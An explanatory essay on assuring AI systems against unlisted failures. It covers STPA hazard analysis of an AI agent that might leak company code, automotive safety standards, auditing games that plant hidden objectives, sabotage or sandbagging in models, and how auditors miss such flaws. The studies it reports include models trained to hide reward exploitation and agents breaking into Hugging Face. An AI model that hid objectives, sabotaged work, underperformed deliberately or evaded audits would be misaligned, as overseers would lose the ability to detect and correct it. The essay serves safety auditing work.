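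### STPA and the late shutdown

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map which people and components give orders to which others, and what feedback they get. For each order, called a control action, they look for ways it could be unsafe, then for what could cause it to be unsafe.

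Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation. One control action on the map is the safeguards team shutting the agent down. The method prescribes four checks:

- The team doesn't shut the agent down when it leaks data.
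- The team shuts it down when there was no leak.
- The team shuts it down too late.
- The team keeps it shut down for longer than necessary.

In Mylius's account of the late shutdown, the team has detected an attempted leak, but managers want an important piece of research finished. The security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. This could lead to a requirement such as giving the security staff the power to stop any run. Nobody would have found the need for it by testing the model, because the weakness is in the company.

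Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff likewise let a test run continue after a security alert, though OpenAI said this was because people had not understood the early signals. But "too late" is one of the four standard checks, so an analyst would have had to consider that staff might stop a run too late.

Mylius applied STPA to an existing safety case, starting from a list of 18 hazards. The analysis added possible causes but no hazards, and Mylius doesn't say how many of the causes were new. The safety case was easy to improve on because it was a sketch that wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that another systematic method would have missed the same causes.

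A pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, is better evidence because it concerned real incidents. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Google itself estimated, in hindsight, that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

STPA also has its own version of full coverage. Mylius numbers the control actions up to at least 24, which makes about 96 checks. An analyst could complete them all and still miss a control action that nobody drew on the diagram. Mylius's diagram, for example, covers only the agent's deployment, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

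### Watching for the unknown and unsafe

ISO 21448, the automotive standard introduced earlier, sorts situations by whether the team knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the invented brake, the four groups might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | A child steps out from behind a van, and tests show that the car brakes too late |
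| Unknown | Someone crosses with an umbrella, which nobody has tried but the car would handle | Someone crosses at night in reflective strips, and nobody knows that the car won't brake |

The team tries to shrink both unsafe groups. Finding the problem with reflective strips moves it from unknown to known, but the car is no safer until someone fixes the fault or keeps the car away from such situations.

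Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, developers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case and keep collecting them after release. One indicator for the brake might be how often the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian at speed. An indicator based on outcomes can pick up an unlisted failure, because a rate higher than the safety case allows is a defeater for one of its claims even if nobody yet knows the cause.

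A fleet also has far more encounters than a test programme. In the earlier example, 4,000 random encounters would probably have included nobody in reflective clothing at night, since only one pedestrian in 10,000 wore it. With 100,000 encounters, the chance of meeting none of these people falls below 0.01%, but the fleet would by then have failed to brake for about ten of them.

The log also has to record the failure. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian may record an empty road, so the indicator needs a second source of data, such as another sensor or reports from the public.

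Both standards describe a process, but following it does not prove that the unknown unsafe group gets smaller. To show that it does, a developer would need to publish the number of new failure types found per million miles over several years, on similar roads and with a steady effort to spot them. The team behind the prostate cancer software found new hazards during use, as is meant to happen under the standards, but one such case does not show how many remained. Each retraining could also add new hazards.

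### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well a search for unlisted failures works by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the way its answers were scored and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

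People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the game's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that failures often came from fixing on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. At the single-agent rate, just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooled agents were probably making similar mistakes, or the pooling step was losing correct answers. Tools for searching the training data and for reading the model's internal activity were key to the agents' success, and outside auditors often have neither.

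Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, using two training methods. They then used two more methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The auditing agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue.

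Some of the agents could also read results from Petri, an automated tester that started from 106 preset instructions. This changed what they found:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Agents with Petri's results did about a third as much probing of their own as agents without them, and often pursued suspicions that came from Petri. A list of starting points can therefore help a search but also narrow it.

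The agents also found clues more easily than they understood them. One planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer.

### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. It also didn't penalize the agent for making nine wrong guesses out of ten.

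*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

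The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations were nearly always right, but it lost the evidence by averaging scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious ones.

These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and five models is a small sample. By the same calculation as for three passed tests, detecting all three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. In a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform. They at first classified one of five models correctly and flagged all three sound ones, and later classified two of five correctly.

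The most detailed figures on false alarms come from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare and planted a flaw in 24 of them. One model, for instance, reversed the effect of age. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

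These rates make a reported problem weak evidence of a serious flaw. An auditor with this record would report something on nearly every model. If one model in 20 has a serious flaw, a report would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to less than 6%. A report is stronger evidence if the developer counts only the first problem on each list, and only when a program confirms it on the model. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 72 runs, while the first problem passed this check in 6 of the 24 runs on clean models. A confirmed first problem would raise the chance of a flaw to about 17%.

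The 96% also applies only to the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang described in their prompt, because every planted flaw was one of these. A script written to check for the same three kinds found all 24 planted flaws. As Liu and Yang acknowledge, their study doesn't show what a language model would find if the prompt didn't describe the kind of flaw, which is the case that matters most for unlisted failures.

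The other auditors also had hints. Those in Treutlein and colleagues' game knew to look for sabotage, and the *AuditBench* agent knew to look for one planted behaviour. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has any flaws, or how many.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. There is good reason to doubt that they are, and the rate for planted flaws could be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones.

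A flaw planted in a model to test a method can be too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specially trained models with the originals. The differences in internal activity revealed the subject of the training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The researchers concluded that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many aims and would leave weaker, more scattered ones.

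Planting a flaw in a model can also damage the model in ways that hide the flaw. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied small models with a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for reasons got none. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, which left the models' general abilities closer to normal. The results of one auditing tool, which reads off the words that a model's middle layers are leading towards, improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most.

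The same pattern appeared in 19 models from another 2026 study, the *Model Organism Lottery*, which planted three harmless quirks using up to seven training methods. The tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. With only three quirks, this may not hold more widely, but two models can show a planted behaviour equally often and still differ in how easily an auditor finds it.

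In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that acquired its faults by accident.

There is some direct evidence that this method can find natural behaviours that are on nobody's list. In its assessment of Claude 4, Anthropic used one of its agents that had found seven of ten planted behaviours. The agent found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into spiritual language that the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The method also misses some behaviours, since METR knew of minor misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's later assessment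 had not caught. Neither case provides a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such behaviours there were to find.

### Turning failures into requirements

Once a search has found a failure, somebody has to decide what to change. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a procedure for this called REAL. They start from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

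D, S ⊨ R

The formula means that if the assumptions D about the surroundings hold, the system S meets the requirements R. A failure in a realistic situation shows that the formula is false for that situation. The team groups similar failures, names the obstacle behind them, and changes the system, the requirements or the assumptions before searching again.

The example is another automatic brake in a driving simulator. A program generated scenes by combining features such as the pedestrian's size, direction, clothing and the weather. The detector handled adults fairly well but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs:

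| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Larger detector | More accurate, but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

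The 8% rate comes from two collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. Braking at 30% confidence should also cause more unnecessary stops, but the study gives no figure for these.

The repairs are standard, and Bennaceur and colleagues say that their results don't isolate the effect of REAL. They didn't compare it with another procedure or involve any outside stakeholders. A team that simply retrained its detector on more pictures of children might have done as well. REAL adds a record that links each failure to an obstacle, a changed requirement or assumption, and a repair. Here the team wrote down limits on visibility and required levels of speed and confidence, all of which could become new rows in a matrix.

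REAL finds missing detail more readily than missing hazards. "Detect pedestrians" was already a requirement, and somebody had already chosen size and weather as features to vary. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim completeness, and note that including a dog running into the road would require extending the program that generates the scenes.

Changing the assumptions is also risky. If the car fails in fog, the team can make the formula true again by declaring fog outside the permitted conditions. The matrix then returns to 100% coverage without any change to the car, which is legitimate only if something stops people from driving it in fog.

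### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can establish that a property holds for every input, which no number of tests can do. For example, a proof could show that a library for reading image files can't crash with a memory error in single-threaded programs on any input up to a fixed size. Millions of passed tests would only put an upper limit on how often such crashes occur.

The proof doesn't cover multithreaded programs or inputs above the size limit, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

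A proof can be correct and still omit a property the program needs. Suppose a team proves that a sorting program always returns its items in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The team also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The proof checker won't supply that requirement, but once somebody states it, a proof attempt will immediately expose the bad program.

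A proof gives certainty for one row of a matrix, under the stated conditions, whereas tests check only a sample of cases. Trying to write a proof may also help indirectly with missing rows, because people have to spell out assumptions they would otherwise leave vague. Proofs help less with a pedestrian detector, since nobody can define exactly how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Engineers can still prove narrower things about the system around it, such as that the brakes engage whenever the detector reports a person.

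### A matrix that reports its own limits

A traceability matrix can't list failures nobody has thought of, but it can come with a description of how hard people looked for them. Mylius recommends part of this, asking AI companies to name their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks. Mylius also suggests that a company try STPA on one danger, record the cost, and compare the results with its existing list. Treutlein and colleagues already report their search effort in a usable form, giving the number of conversations and the hours of human review.

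For the invented brake, suppose that two teams work separately, and that every hazard they find gets a requirement and a passed test. The description might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source of the rows | Team A used a control map and found 24 hazards. Team B used crash reports and found 15 |
| Overlap | Both teams found 10 of the same hazards, so there are 29 in all |
| Search effort | 200 hours for each team |
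| New discoveries | Team B found 5 hazards that Team A had missed, the last of them in its final week |
| Conditions left out | Snow, and any road above 40 miles per hour |

The overlap makes it possible to estimate N, the number of rows that a safe system would need, which the matrix alone can't provide. Team B independently found 10 of Team A's 24 hazards, or about 42%. If it found the same share of all hazards, then its 15 are 42% of the total:

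N ≈ 24 × 15 / 10 = 36.

The matrix shows coverage of 29/29 hazards, or 100%, but the estimate suggests about 29/36, or 81%. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Hazards that neither method could reveal don't affect the estimate, so 36 is better read as a rough minimum.

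The rate of new discoveries falls when few hazards remain, but also when a team gets tired or repeats an exhausted method, so the team should report the rate per hour of search and separately for each method. If Team A found nothing new in its last 50 hours and Team B then found five more hazards, Team A's lack of new finds was a sign that it had exhausted its method, not that its list was complete. Where there is a log of failures, a Good-Turing estimate would serve a similar purpose to the discovery rate.

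A developer could then replace "100% requirements coverage" with "All 29 listed hazards have requirements whose tests passed. Two teams each spent 200 hours searching for hazards, and the second was still finding new ones in its last week."
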